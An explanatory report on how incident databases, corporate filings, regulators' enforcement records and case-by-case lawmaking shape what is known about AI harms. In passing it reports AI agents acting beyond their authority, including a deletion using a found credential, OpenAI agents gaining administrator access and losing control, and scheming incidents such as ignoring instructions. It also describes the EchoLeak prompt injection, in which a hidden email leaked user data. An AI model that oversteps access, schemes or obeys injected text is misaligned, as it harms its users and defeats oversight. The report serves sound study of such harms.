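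### Slow harms to children

For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI had harmed a child or could plausibly have done so. They took 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 47 from the AI Incident Database and 141 from AIAAIC, another public repository. After a pilot round, two researchers independently coded each incident for the harm to the child, the wider harm to society and the main thing that went wrong. Their agreement, checked on 150 incidents, was good enough to support tentative conclusions about the types of harm, but only just good enough for the causes.

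The largest category, with 475 incidents, was harm to a child's dignity or identity. Sexualisation accounted for 316 of these. In one case, pupils at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of girls in their classes. Psychological harm came second with 409 incidents, including 79 of addiction or compulsive use and 69 of self-harm. The researchers coded 85 incidents as physical harm. They attributed 196 incidents mainly to technical failures, and 779 to the way people or organisations had deployed and overseen the system.

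Jiao and colleagues warn that these figures describe only what gets reported. A case involving fake nude images of a classmate has a date, a victim and often a police investigation for a journalist to write about, while a child's gradual dependence on a chatbot may never involve a newsworthy event. The researchers included a category for desensitisation, for instance, but found no incidents to put in it.

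The study contains only reported cases, so it can't show how many slow harms are missing, but surveys give some idea of how large the gap could be. Mengesha and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 52% of American teenagers said they regularly used AI companions. The United States has around 20 million people aged 13 to 17, so if only 1% of the regular users became dependent, there would be about 100,000 cases. The 1% is invented, but even a rate a hundred times lower would produce more cases than the 79 in the study, which come from many countries over several years.

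### Incidents that companies do not disclose

Companies could fill some of the gaps in news coverage by reporting their own incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examines whether they do so in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. Listed companies must tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important.

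The researchers merged the same three databases into 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. The OECD monitor supplied 6,129 of these, well below the number it had listed a few months earlier, partly because the researchers removed events in which AI had caused no harm and merged duplicates. They used a language model to sort both the incidents and the risks in 18,229 filings into 24 types. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had made suitable filings both before and after the incident.

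In half of these incidents (950), the company disclosed that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next filing. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, disclosed the first type of risk in its filings but not the second.

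Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. When the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents, companies appeared to have disclosed 29% of the harms to society in advance, compared with 1% in the real data. The gap is more probably due to the fact that harming the public rarely costs a company money, because few people have grounds to sue.

The companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%). An analyst who added these filings to an incident database would gain few new incidents, and the database would still depend on outsiders noticing what went wrong. The true level of disclosure may be lower than the study suggests, because a general warning about a type of risk was enough to count. The study also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which made no such filings in the period, although OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

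### What entries about AI agents lack

Journalists can usually report what an agent did and who was affected, but they rarely see the records needed to find the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes three kinds of information that an investigator needs.

| Information | Examples | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Instructions, web pages and emails the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions | Whether somebody told the agent to do it, tricked it or did neither |
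| System documentation and configuration | Model version, settings, recent changes, the software around the model | Whether an update or design choice made the failure likely |
| Tools and permissions | Accounts, passwords, available actions, error messages | Whether the agent had more access than the task required |

EchoLeak was a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public notices did not include the logs or details of its defences. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the model mistook the attacker's text for a genuine request or recognised it as suspect and followed it anyway. They also can't judge how well the fix works.

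The PocketOS deletion is easier to understand because the press reported where the agent found the credential it used. That detail points to a permissions problem, which a business could address by keeping such credentials where agents can't access them.

Missing configuration data also makes agent incidents hard to count. Without the model version, an analyst can't tell whether five entries about five companies all result from one faulty update or are unrelated.

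By the time an entry appears, the logs may no longer exist. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. It had agreed with some business customers to keep nothing. If agent incidents took as long to reach the database as the self-driving ones, most ordinary logs would be gone about five months before the entry appeared.

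Social media can supply some of what the press leaves out. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue that news-based databases are poorly suited to technical incidents in which nobody dies. They searched X for screenshots and links showing what an AI system had said or done. From more than 183,000 transcripts posted between October 2025 and March 2026, they identified 698 incidents related to scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that the system's developers or users did not intend. Their count includes behaviour that might lead to scheming, such as ignoring a direct instruction. None was catastrophic, though some caused real damage, such as the loss of important files.

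Collecting incidents from posts on X has its own selection effects. People who post there about AI agents are often professionals or already interested in AI safety, and if an agent successfully conceals what it is doing, its user has nothing to post. People can also fake screenshots. But the posted transcripts often include the instructions and the agent's replies, so a researcher can examine part of the log that a news article would leave out.

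### When trends are safer than levels

The number of entries in a database depends on three things:

entries = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms recorded

To estimate the level of harm from a database's entries, an analyst needs to know what share of harms it records. Comparing two years does not require knowing that share, as long as it stays the same. If a database records 1 in 1,000 harms in both years and the entries double, the harms have doubled too. The same applies to part of the self-harm estimate. If the true share of users with suicidal conversations was 0.3% in both years instead of 0.15%, the number of conversations would double in both, but the fall from 60% to 33% would not change.

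The share of harmful conversations that gets recorded can change. Entries about self-harm increased sixfold while estimated harmful conversations increased by a factor of 1.7, which implies that the recorded share grew by a factor of about 3.6. Counting only individual cases, which rose from two to six, the share grew by a factor of about 1.8. These numbers are tiny, but an increase is plausible because, after the Raines sued in August 2025, a journalist who heard about a similar death had a reason to ask whether a chatbot was involved.

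News attention per fatal aviation accident rose between 1996 and 2017 even though accidents became less frequent, according to research by van der Meer and colleagues cited in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026). An analyst who counted news stories could have missed much of the improvement in safety.

Attention can also fade as a technology becomes ordinary. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use from 2023 to 2025. Incidents roughly doubled each year, but use grew much faster, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. The incident index combined entries from the AI Incident Database with lawsuits and company figures. The researchers suspect that under-reporting in the database has grown as editors and journalists lose interest in familiar failures. If the share of incidents recorded across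 the whole index had dropped to about a fifth of its 2023 level, safety would not have improved.

The fall appeared in 44 of the 45 versions of the analysis that left out one or two data sources. A single odd source is therefore unlikely to have produced it, but the test would not detect a decline in reporting that affected most of the sources. The lead author works for a company that insures AI agents. He and his colleagues describe the result as directional rather than definitive.

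Researchers can try to measure attention separately from incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 4.9 times as many incidents in the last month of their study as in the first, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. Attention therefore probably explains only part of the increase. But people may also have used agents more over those six months, so the figures don't show that each agent became more likely to scheme.

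Trends in deliberate attacks are even harder to classify, because nobody reports failed attempts. Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms and on deepfake scams, and could not classify the trend in either.

A trend is most reliable when an analyst uses one database, searches it the same way each time and leaves out roughly the last six months. Press interest in the harm should also have stayed fairly steady, so a period that includes a famous lawsuit is a bad choice. Comparing the levels of two kinds of harm, even in the same year, works only if the database records a similar share of each. In the invented example, those shares differed 34-fold.

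## Reading regulators' enforcement records

Unlike the editors of incident databases, regulators can demand documents and act for people who never complained, so their enforcement records include some harms that never made the news. But many enforcement cases against AI companies began with a news story or followed a private lawsuit, so enforcement records share the gaps of the other records and have others of their own.

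### What a regulator acts on

A regulator can act only on harms that its statute covers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on deceptive and unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. European data protection authorities enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers information about identifiable people. If an AI agent deletes a company's stock records, it may have misled no consumer and touched no personal data, so neither the FTC nor a data protection authority has an obvious case.

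The regulator also has to find out about the harm. People complain only about injuries they have noticed, so complaints leave out many of the same harms that lawsuits do. Press reports reflect what journalists find interesting. Inspectors can discover harm that nobody else has noticed, but they have to decide where to look. The law requires companies to report a few kinds of event, such as leaks of personal data in Europe.

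Finally, the regulator has to pick cases it can win with the staff it has. Portugal's data protection authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and imposed two fines, totaling €47,000. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*, one reason is that defendants must submit documents on paper, in duplicate, which the authority's staff then scan and send back. Across the European Economic Area, 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, so an analyst who counts only fines misses almost 99% of cases.

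### Data that legal procedures produce by accident

In *Law as a Lamppost*, Freilich (2025) argues that legal procedures create, usually unintentionally, much of the data that researchers and officials later rely on. Her title comes from the joke about a drunk man who looks for his keys under a lamppost because that is where the light is.

Her clearest example is injuries at work. American employers generally have to report an employee's injury to the state so that the employee can receive compensation. Many states publish these reports, and government agencies use them to decide which hazards to study and which safety projects to fund. Independent contractors, such as Uber drivers, are mostly not covered, and nobody collects reports of their injuries in the same way. Courts first distinguished employees from contractors to decide when an employer was liable for a worker's actions, but the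 distinction now also affects whose injuries agencies spend money to prevent.

Trial procedure has a similar effect. Judges usually explain their decisions in writing, while juries normally announce only who won and how much they get. In a set of American state trials from 2005, juries heard 98.7% of the medical malpractice cases and 3.5% of the mortgage foreclosures, largely because people can usually ask for a jury when they sue for money but not when they want only a court order.

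The same rule may affect what researchers learn about AI. If the Raines' suit over their son's death goes to trial, the jury may produce little more than a verdict and a damages figure. In its suit over OpenAI's agents, California seeks court orders and civil penalties, so a judge would probably try the case and publish detailed findings. Researchers would then have far more to read about the agents than about the death, for reasons unrelated to how serious either harm was.

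### The Federal Trade Commission

In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. Most were about companies that exaggerated what their AI could do, which Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* calls "AI washing". DoNotPay, for example, had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it was as good as a human one, and agreed to pay $193,000. Such cases are fairly easy to prove because the advertisement is public and the company either has evidence for it or does not. The number of these cases is therefore a poor guide to how much harm false advertising about AI does compared with the use of AI.

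The case against Rytr differed from the other four. Rytr sold a writing tool that could generate customer reviews, and the FTC objected that users could flood the market with fake ones. Rytr accepted an order in 2024. In December 2025 the FTC set the order aside, saying that the complaint had not met the statute's requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) reports that only two commissioners made the decision because the other three seats were empty.

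The FTC's decision to set aside its Rytr order was the first reversal under a White House plan that told the agency to review all its past orders, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. Frankfurt Kurnit's *No More Rytr's Block* reports that the FTC reopened more orders in 2025 than in any earlier year. An analyst who collected the orders in 2024 would therefore have a different record from one who collected them in 2026, even for the same products and years.

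The dispute over Rytr also bears on harms that have not happened yet. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* quotes Melissa Holyoak, a commissioner at the time of the original order, who wrote that unfairness "requires proof – not speculation – of harm". The statute covers practices that are likely to cause injury, but the commissioners decide how likely the injury must be. A majority that shares Holyoak's view will bring few cases over AI systems that are dangerous but have not yet injured anyone.

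In its case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, the FTC could point to people who had already been harmed. Between 2012 and 2020, the chain used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. In one five-day period, the system sent more than 900 alerts about the person in one photo, from more than 130 stores between New York and Seattle. Staff searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. A customer whom staff followed around one store could not have known about the alerts in other stores, but the FTC could compile them. In December 2023, Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using the technology for security, without paying a fine. The company closed its last stores in October 2025, so the ban now has little practical effect.

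The FTC can also demand information without accusing anyone. In September 2025, about two weeks after the Raines sued, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. The orders are not findings of harm, but the answers could be more useful to an analyst than a fine because they may include how many children use each product, a figure missing from both the docket and the incident databases.

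### State attorneys general

In January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue Character.AI, alleging that the app exposes children to sexual conduct, exploitation and substance abuse. The state sued under its laws on data privacy and on unfair and deceptive practices. In Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026), Kristen Mathews, a lawyer at Cooley, expects the protection of young people to affect chatbot companies most because "it's resonating most with people". Voters elect most state attorneys general, so public concern can influence which harms appear in the enforcement record.

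On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint alleges that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable, with penalties that could run into billions of dollars. Bond adds that Florida's attorney general is conducting a separate criminal investigation over the shooting at Florida State University.

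The eight states that sued OpenAI in October made many of the same claims that states had brought against Meta over social media, which Meta settled in August. Bernard and Hendrix report that the complaints accuse OpenAI of encouraging dependence on its product and collecting children's data without proper consent. States save money by sharing lawyers and by reusing a case that has already produced a settlement, but reusing cases also makes them more likely to sue over AI harms that resemble those of social media.

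California sued on 16 November, and *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety* (Campbell, 2026) reported another suit a day later. By then, at least eleven states had sued OpenAI. Agents are the main subject of one of the eleven suits (9%), but at least nine (82%) mention them, including the eight October complaints. The higher figure is mostly the result of one group of lawyers choosing to include a shared passage.

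California's case against OpenAI began with the company's own disclosure. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach on 21 July (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The state opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

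The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and has engaged constructively with the state.

Even so, the investigation added to the public record. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while Forlini counted 19 incidents on the company's disclosure page. The counts may use different dates and definitions, but an analyst who relied on the company's page would have had a much lower number. The complaint also describes an attack in which OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI itself, which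 no outsider would have had a reason to sue over.

### European data protection authorities

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened its case against the companion chatbot Replika on its own initiative after reading press reports. It blocked the service from using Italians' data in February 2023, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In 2025 it fined Replika's maker, Luka, €5 million. An appeal was pending when the Garante announced the fine in *AI* (2025).

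The violations listed in the EDPB's *AI* are all breaches of the GDPR, including the lack of a proper legal basis for using people's data. An analyst who sorts cases by the law the company broke will put Replika under privacy, although much of the original concern was about what the chatbot might say to a child.

The Garante's case against OpenAI followed a fault in March 2023 that let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the authority temporarily banned ChatGPT from using Italians' data. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million for failing to report the leak, training on personal data without an adequate legal basis and having no age checks, among other things.

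The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine in March 2026. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary, and in February 2024 Ireland's authority took over responsibility for the company. The court held that Italy's authority should therefore have handed over the case before deciding it. The court examined only this one of OpenAI's ten arguments, so it did not decide whether the company had broken the law. An analyst who records the outcome as "OpenAI won" should record that as well.

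According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), this was the only final GDPR decision in Europe about the period when ChatGPT launched, so a count of the fines that survived would be zero for that period. But regulators got companies to change their practices without needing a fine. Within weeks of the temporary ban, OpenAI had added a privacy notice, an age check and a way for users to keep their data out of training. Ireland's authority later got Meta to pause its AI training on Europeans' public posts for almost a year. It also took X to court, and X agreed to stop using such posts to train its chatbot Grok.

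A fine can also stay in a regulator's records without having much effect. Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photos from the web to build a face-search service for police. Britain's regulator fined it £7.5 million in 2022, and a tribunal quashed the fine in 2023. A higher tribunal ruled in October 2025 that British law did apply, but RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026) explains that the higher tribunal sent back the question of whether the fine should stand. In December the higher tribunal let Clearview take the dispute to the Court of Appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

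Italy fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete Italians' data. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces more legal uncertainty in UK and US* reported in 2025 that the company had neither paid the fine nor deleted the data.

### The cases side by side

The table lists these actions by year. Regulators do not always say what prompted an action, so some entries in the third column give only what was already public.

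| Action and year | Harm | How it came to the regulator | Remedy and latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK and Italy, Clearview (2022) | Face images copied without consent | Press reports and campaign groups | UK: £7.5 million, still in dispute. Italy: €20 million, unpaid in 2025 |
| FTC, Rite Aid (2023) | False matches by facial recognition | Not stated; Reuters had reported on the system in 2020 | Five-year ban; the stores have closed |
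| FTC, Rytr (2024) | Possible fake reviews | The agency's own inquiries | Order, set aside in December 2025 |
| Italy, OpenAI (2024) | Leaked data, unlawful training, no age checks | The authority's own inquiry after a leak | €15 million, annulled in March 2026 |
| Italy, Replika (2025) | Unlawful use of data, weak age checks | Press reports | €5 million, under appeal when announced |
| FTC, companion chatbots (2025) | Possible harm to children | The agency's own inquiry, after private suits | Orders to supply information |
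| Kentucky, Character.AI (2026) | Sexual and other harmful content for children | Not stated; private suits came first | Suit, with no reported judgment |
| Florida, OpenAI (2026) | Suicides and shootings | Not stated; private suits came first | Suit, with no reported judgment |
| California, OpenAI (2026) | Break-ins by AI agents | The company's disclosure, then subpoenas | Suit for court orders and penalties |

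Reporters or private claimants had already taken up several of these harms. An analyst who finds a harm in the news, court records and enforcement actions may therefore be counting the same events three times. Its appearance in all three is weak evidence that it is more common than a harm found in only one.

### Self-driving vehicles and compulsory reports

Failures of self-driving vehicles enter a public record even if no one files a claim, complains or writes a news story about them. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, ordered companies to report certain crashes. The order covers robotaxis such as Waymo's and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which a human driver must supervise.

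NHTSA published its first results in June 2022, covering about ten months. Companies had reported 130 crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems. Nobody was hurt in 108 of them (83%), so most would never have led to an injury claim. Companies had also reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance, of which 273 were Teslas. Tesla had far more of these cars on the road than most of its rivals, and its cars send crash data to the company automatically. Other manufacturers often learn of a crash only if a customer tells them, so a company that monitors its cars more closely can appear to make less safe ones because it reports more of its crashes.

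The order does not require companies to report mileage, so analysts have to get it from company publications and state permit reports. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that reported self-driving crashes per million miles fell by about 42% between 2024 and 2025.

Part of that fall may come from a change in the rules. In June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of minor self-driving crashes with less than $1,000 of property damage. At the 2024 rate of 9.4 crashes per million miles, the 187 million miles driven in 2025 would have produced about 1,760 reports, roughly 740 more than the 1,021 that companies made. If the cars had become no safer, the new threshold would have had to remove all 740 in about half a year. That seems like too many for the rule change to explain the whole fall, though the mileage figures are estimates.

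Comparisons with human drivers are harder because the records cover different kinds of crashes and roads. American police record about 6 million crashes a year over roughly 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 per million miles. The reported self-driving rate for 2025 is nearly three times as high, but NHTSA estimates that drivers do not tell the police about 60% of crashes without injuries. Robotaxis also drive mostly in cities, where minor collisions are common, and their reports include crashes in which another driver hit a stationary robotaxi. A fair comparison would match crash severity and road type.

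Companies can also distort what they report. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian in San Francisco into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports to NHTSA, and later paid a $1.5 million penalty to the agency and a $500,000 criminal fine. Tesla has had its crash descriptions redacted as confidential. Sometimes the manufacturer and the operator both report the same crash, so an analyst has to remove duplicates.

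NHTSA's order requires companies to report crashes but not most near misses, so the agency has depended on someone having a camera to learn about those. In September 2025 a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. It hit nobody, so Waymo had no crash to report. NHTSA opened an investigation after seeing media coverage, and the school district in Austin, Texas, then supplied about twenty similar cases from cameras on its buses. Waymo recalled its software that December.

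### Which gaps a regulator could close

To tell whether a gap in enforcement records comes from the harm or the institution, an analyst can ask whether a different rule would close it. A rule can help if the harm involves an identifiable event, or if someone already holds data that would reveal a pattern.

One rejected applicant cannot see a pattern of bias in hiring software, but a regulator with the right powers could demand the scores from the vendor or the employers. The shortage of enforcement cases therefore comes mainly from limits on regulators' powers. The large number of AI washing cases also reflects the FTC's statute and how easy these cases are to prove.

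A child's growing dependence on a chatbot may have no specific date, so a reporting order modelled on NHTSA's would miss most such cases, even if every company obeyed it. Regulators would need repeated surveys instead.

Unauthorised actions by agents fall between these two. They are events that usually leave logs, so a duty to report them could add many more to the record. But they are easier to miss than crashes. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach from Hugging Face and took months to find some of its other incidents. A developer can't report an action it hasn't detected, so the count would still depend on how well each company monitors its agents, and the company that monitors most closely might report the most, as with Tesla.

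A regulator could collect only near misses for a catastrophe that has not happened. It would have to define near misses before they occurred, and a definition based on damage can easily leave them out, as the school buses show.

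## Testing whether AI rules follow the first cases

The gaps in these records matter more because judges and legislators make rules from them. Judges have little choice, because they make law only by deciding the disputes people bring. Legislators have more freedom, but they also often act after a single striking event. Long before anyone sued a chatbot company, legal scholars were debating how much making rules from such cases distorts the law, and their arguments suggest a way to test the AI rules made so far.

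### How one dispute can shape a general rule

Judges build up the common law through their decisions. In 1870 Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, praised it because it "decides the case first and determines the principle afterwards". Defenders of this method think that a real dispute shows the judge what a rule will do in practice. Schauer argued in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006) that the dispute may mislead the judge instead.

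A judge who writes a rule for many future cases needs some idea of what they will be like, but knows only the current one in detail. Psychologists have found that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a tendency called the availability heuristic. A judge who has just worked through one dispute will therefore tend to think that future disputes will resemble it. Knowing about this bias helps only a little, because people who start from one example usually adjust too little when they think about others.

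The judge also has to decide the case. If a fair result for the two parties requires a certain rule, the judge may adopt it even though it will be unfair to other people.

In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), an Alabama official had won $500,000 over small errors in a civil rights advertisement. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper and made it very hard for any public official to win a libel suit. Most such suits concern more ordinary reports, such as one that a local official took bribes. Schauer thinks the same justices would almost certainly have written a different rule if they had started from a typical case, though he doesn't claim that the rule they wrote is wrong.

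Selection also makes it harder for later cases to correct such mistakes. Once a rule makes the outcome clear, even if that outcome is wrong, the people it disadvantages expect to lose, so they settle or never sue. Courts then get few chances to reconsider the rule. They may also change good rules, because a rule that works 99 times in 100 can look faulty to judges who see only the case where it fails. Schauer advises courts to wait until they have seen several cases, and to decide the early ones on narrow grounds. He admits that his own examples may be unrepresentative, so they show that the distortion can happen but not how often.

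### Why legislatures have the same problem

American legislators often name laws after victims. Megan's Law, which requires released sex offenders to register, is named after a murdered child. The Brady Law on gun sales is named after President Reagan's press secretary, who was shot when a gunman tried to kill Reagan, although few gun crimes involve presidents. Schauer and Zeckhauser argue in *The Trouble with Cases* (2010) that such laws carry the same risk as a judge's ruling, because legislators will want the law to deal with the case that prompted it.

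The people who choose the examples also prefer sympathetic ones. A lawyer choosing someone to represent a class of claimants might pick a typical member or an unusually sympathetic one, but never an unusually unsympathetic one. Politicians choose stories for their speeches in the same way. Schauer and Zeckhauser argue that the lessons of a famous case hold for situations that closely resemble it, but that rule-makers also apply them to situations that resemble it less closely. They call this the penumbra problem, after the half-lit edge of a shadow. In their view, it is almost always present in litigation, because a court must have a case in front of it, but only sometimes present in legislation.

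A verdict can change conduct even if it sets no precedent. After a jury made McDonald's pay a customer burned by its coffee, other restaurants heard about the award but not about the billions of cups served without injury. AI companies have also reacted to lawsuits without a court rule requiring them to. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued, and Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025.

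### What limits the damage

Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers*, accepts that real disputes distort rules more than they improve them, but she thinks traditional legal habits limit the damage. Judges read earlier decisions before they write their own, looking for a rule to follow or for similar facts. Suppose one person owns the land above a cave and another owns the land with the entrance. A judge who looks up old mineral disputes will see how a rule on underground property worked for other people. Even if the judge decides that caves are not like minerals, he or she will have thought about more than one situation.

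This habit probably helps least when a technology is new. The judge in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI could read many decisions about defective products but hardly any about chatbots.

Sympathy can also affect which comparison a judge finds convincing. Rachlinski's *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking* describes an experiment in which Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon asked people whether a man should be liable for an allegedly defamatory post on an internet bulletin board. Participants who read good things about his character were more likely to side with him. They also changed their minds about whether a bulletin board was like a newspaper, although his character had nothing to do with that question. If judges reason the same way, searching for analogies may give them a justification for the result they already want.

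In another experiment he describes, people set punitive damages for a shocking fraud, a serious injury from a defective product, or both. Awards were higher for the fraud when each person saw only one case, but higher for the injury when people saw both. A court that hears AI cases one at a time could make a similar mistake, because a case can seem extreme for its kind even if that kind of harm is fairly minor.

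Rachlinski thinks neither courts nor legislatures are better lawmakers in general. Appeal judges are further from the witnesses, and courts in different states can try different rules. Courts also see a problem from both sides, since a customer may sue a business in one case and be sued by one in the next. Legislatures are more used to weighing costs and can act before anybody is hurt, but they may fit a law too closely to the story that prompted it.

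He gives the example of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, where chemical waste began leaking into people's gardens and basements in the 1970s. Congress responded with a law that made past polluters and landowners pay to clean up old waste sites. This suited Love Canal, where one company had dumped the waste and could afford to pay. At many other sites, some of the polluters had gone bankrupt, so the remaining companies paid far more than their share. The law also required land where nobody lived to meet clean-up standards suitable for homes. In 1987 the Environmental Protection Agency ranked hazardous waste disposal as the country's sixteenth most serious environmental problem, while the public ranked chemical waste first.

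Rachlinski compares this to overfitting, in which a statistical model matches the quirks of the data used to build it and then predicts new data badly. Publicity about Love Canal may have been useful because it drew attention to a real problem, but the scope of the law was a mistake.

The rules also depend on the lawyers who choose the cases. *Hard Cases Make Bad Law?* (Shahshahani, 2021) mathematically models a court that wants a good general rule but also wants to spare a party in special hardship. In the model, the court is more likely to bend the rule when the dispute is important or its facts are close to the legal line. Lawyers who pick cases to change the law produce better rules than random selection would, even if their aims are extreme, as long as they have only modest control over which cases reach the court. This is because they avoid cases that would tempt the court into a rule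 they dislike, and many of those rules would be bad for everyone else too. If lawyers with extreme aims have a lot of control, the rules are worse than under random selection.

A few firms prepared many of the suits against OpenAI, so they have more influence than lawyers usually do over the facts that judges see. OpenAI can limit that influence by offering to settle the cases it least wants a court to decide.

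### What litigation can do for AI law

Solow-Niederman applies Schauer's argument to generative AI, using examples that include a suit by the photo agency Getty Images against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Getty's complaint shows a real photograph of a football match beside a generated picture with a blurred version of Getty's watermark, in which a player's leg bends unnaturally and two players' arms merge. The ugliness of the picture might influence a judge, although it has little to do with whether the copying was legal. The watermark matters to Getty's trademark claim, but no other generative AI suit at the time included a trademark claim. A copyright ruling influenced by these details could affect many companies whose products never reproduce a watermark.

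She thinks litigation can bring out useful facts as well as put problems on the public agenda. A court can examine how a particular person used ChatGPT and what data the company took, which may be more informative than speculation about privacy in general. If a company admitted in court that it had never tested its training data for bias, for example, a legislature might require such tests.

Litigation can also pressure companies to reveal information, though they sometimes avoid doing so. When OpenAI tried to move Mark Walters's defamation suit to federal court, the federal judge told it to name the members of the companies in its ownership structure, to establish which states they were citizens of. OpenAI withdrew its request instead, and the case went back to state court.

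Solow-Niederman suggests that the country may need more AI litigation to reduce the harm from bad rulings. That makes sense if the additional suits come from different kinds of claimants, since more copyright suits by publishers would do little to broaden a judge's view of AI.

### Whether the ROSS case set the rule for generative AI

Another of her concerns is path dependence, which means that an early decision shapes later ones even when it was a poor starting point. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* is a good test. In May 2020, two and a half years before ChatGPT was released, Thomson Reuters sued ROSS for using case summaries from Westlaw, its legal research service, to train a rival search tool. Because the suit started early, a ruling about a search tool for lawyers could have become the leading authority on training chatbots with books and newspapers.

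So far that has not happened. The trial judge rejected ROSS's fair use defence in February 2025 but noted that its tool was not generative AI. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, also ruled against ROSS on 29 September 2026. According to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026), the court distinguished the tool from generative AI and so left the larger question open. Schauer recommends this sort of narrow ruling.

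The Third Circuit could also see how the arguments from the first case worked with other facts, because two California judges had ruled on generative AI in June 2025. Its decisions bind federal courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, but most of the large generative AI suits are in California and New York. Courts there may still follow its reasoning, particularly if a chatbot competes directly with the publications used to train it, as ROSS competed with Westlaw.

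A simulation in the appendix to Schauer and Zeckhauser's chapter helps explain why one ruling may settle so little. Suppose cases differ in only one respect, such as how badly a company misled its investors, on a scale from 0 to 1. If courts have cleared a company that scored 0.64 and held liable one that scored 0.72, only cases between those scores remain uncertain. After 100 decisions, a new case has less than a 2% chance of falling in the uncertain range. That chance rises to more than 20% if cases differ in two respects and almost 50% if they differ in three. If they differ in ten, nearly every new case is uncertain.

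AI copyright suits differ in many ways, including how the company obtained the copies, what its model produces and whether the product competes with the original. A later judge can therefore usually find a reason to treat an early case as different. This reduces the risk that one odd case will determine how all the later ones are decided, but courts may need many years to produce a clear rule.

### What delay costs

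The years a lawsuit takes favour developers if Wilf-Townsend is right that heavy investment makes judges hesitate to order changes. Suppose, with invented figures, that training on copyrighted books will cost authors $5 billion, and that changing the practice would cost developers $1 billion in the first year. A judge who compared the two costs would order the change. If developers kept investing while the case was pending, the change might cost them $10 billion by the fourth year, and the same comparison would lead the judge to leave the practice alone. The harm to authors would be no smaller, and the developers would have made most of the investment after they knew about the lawsuit.

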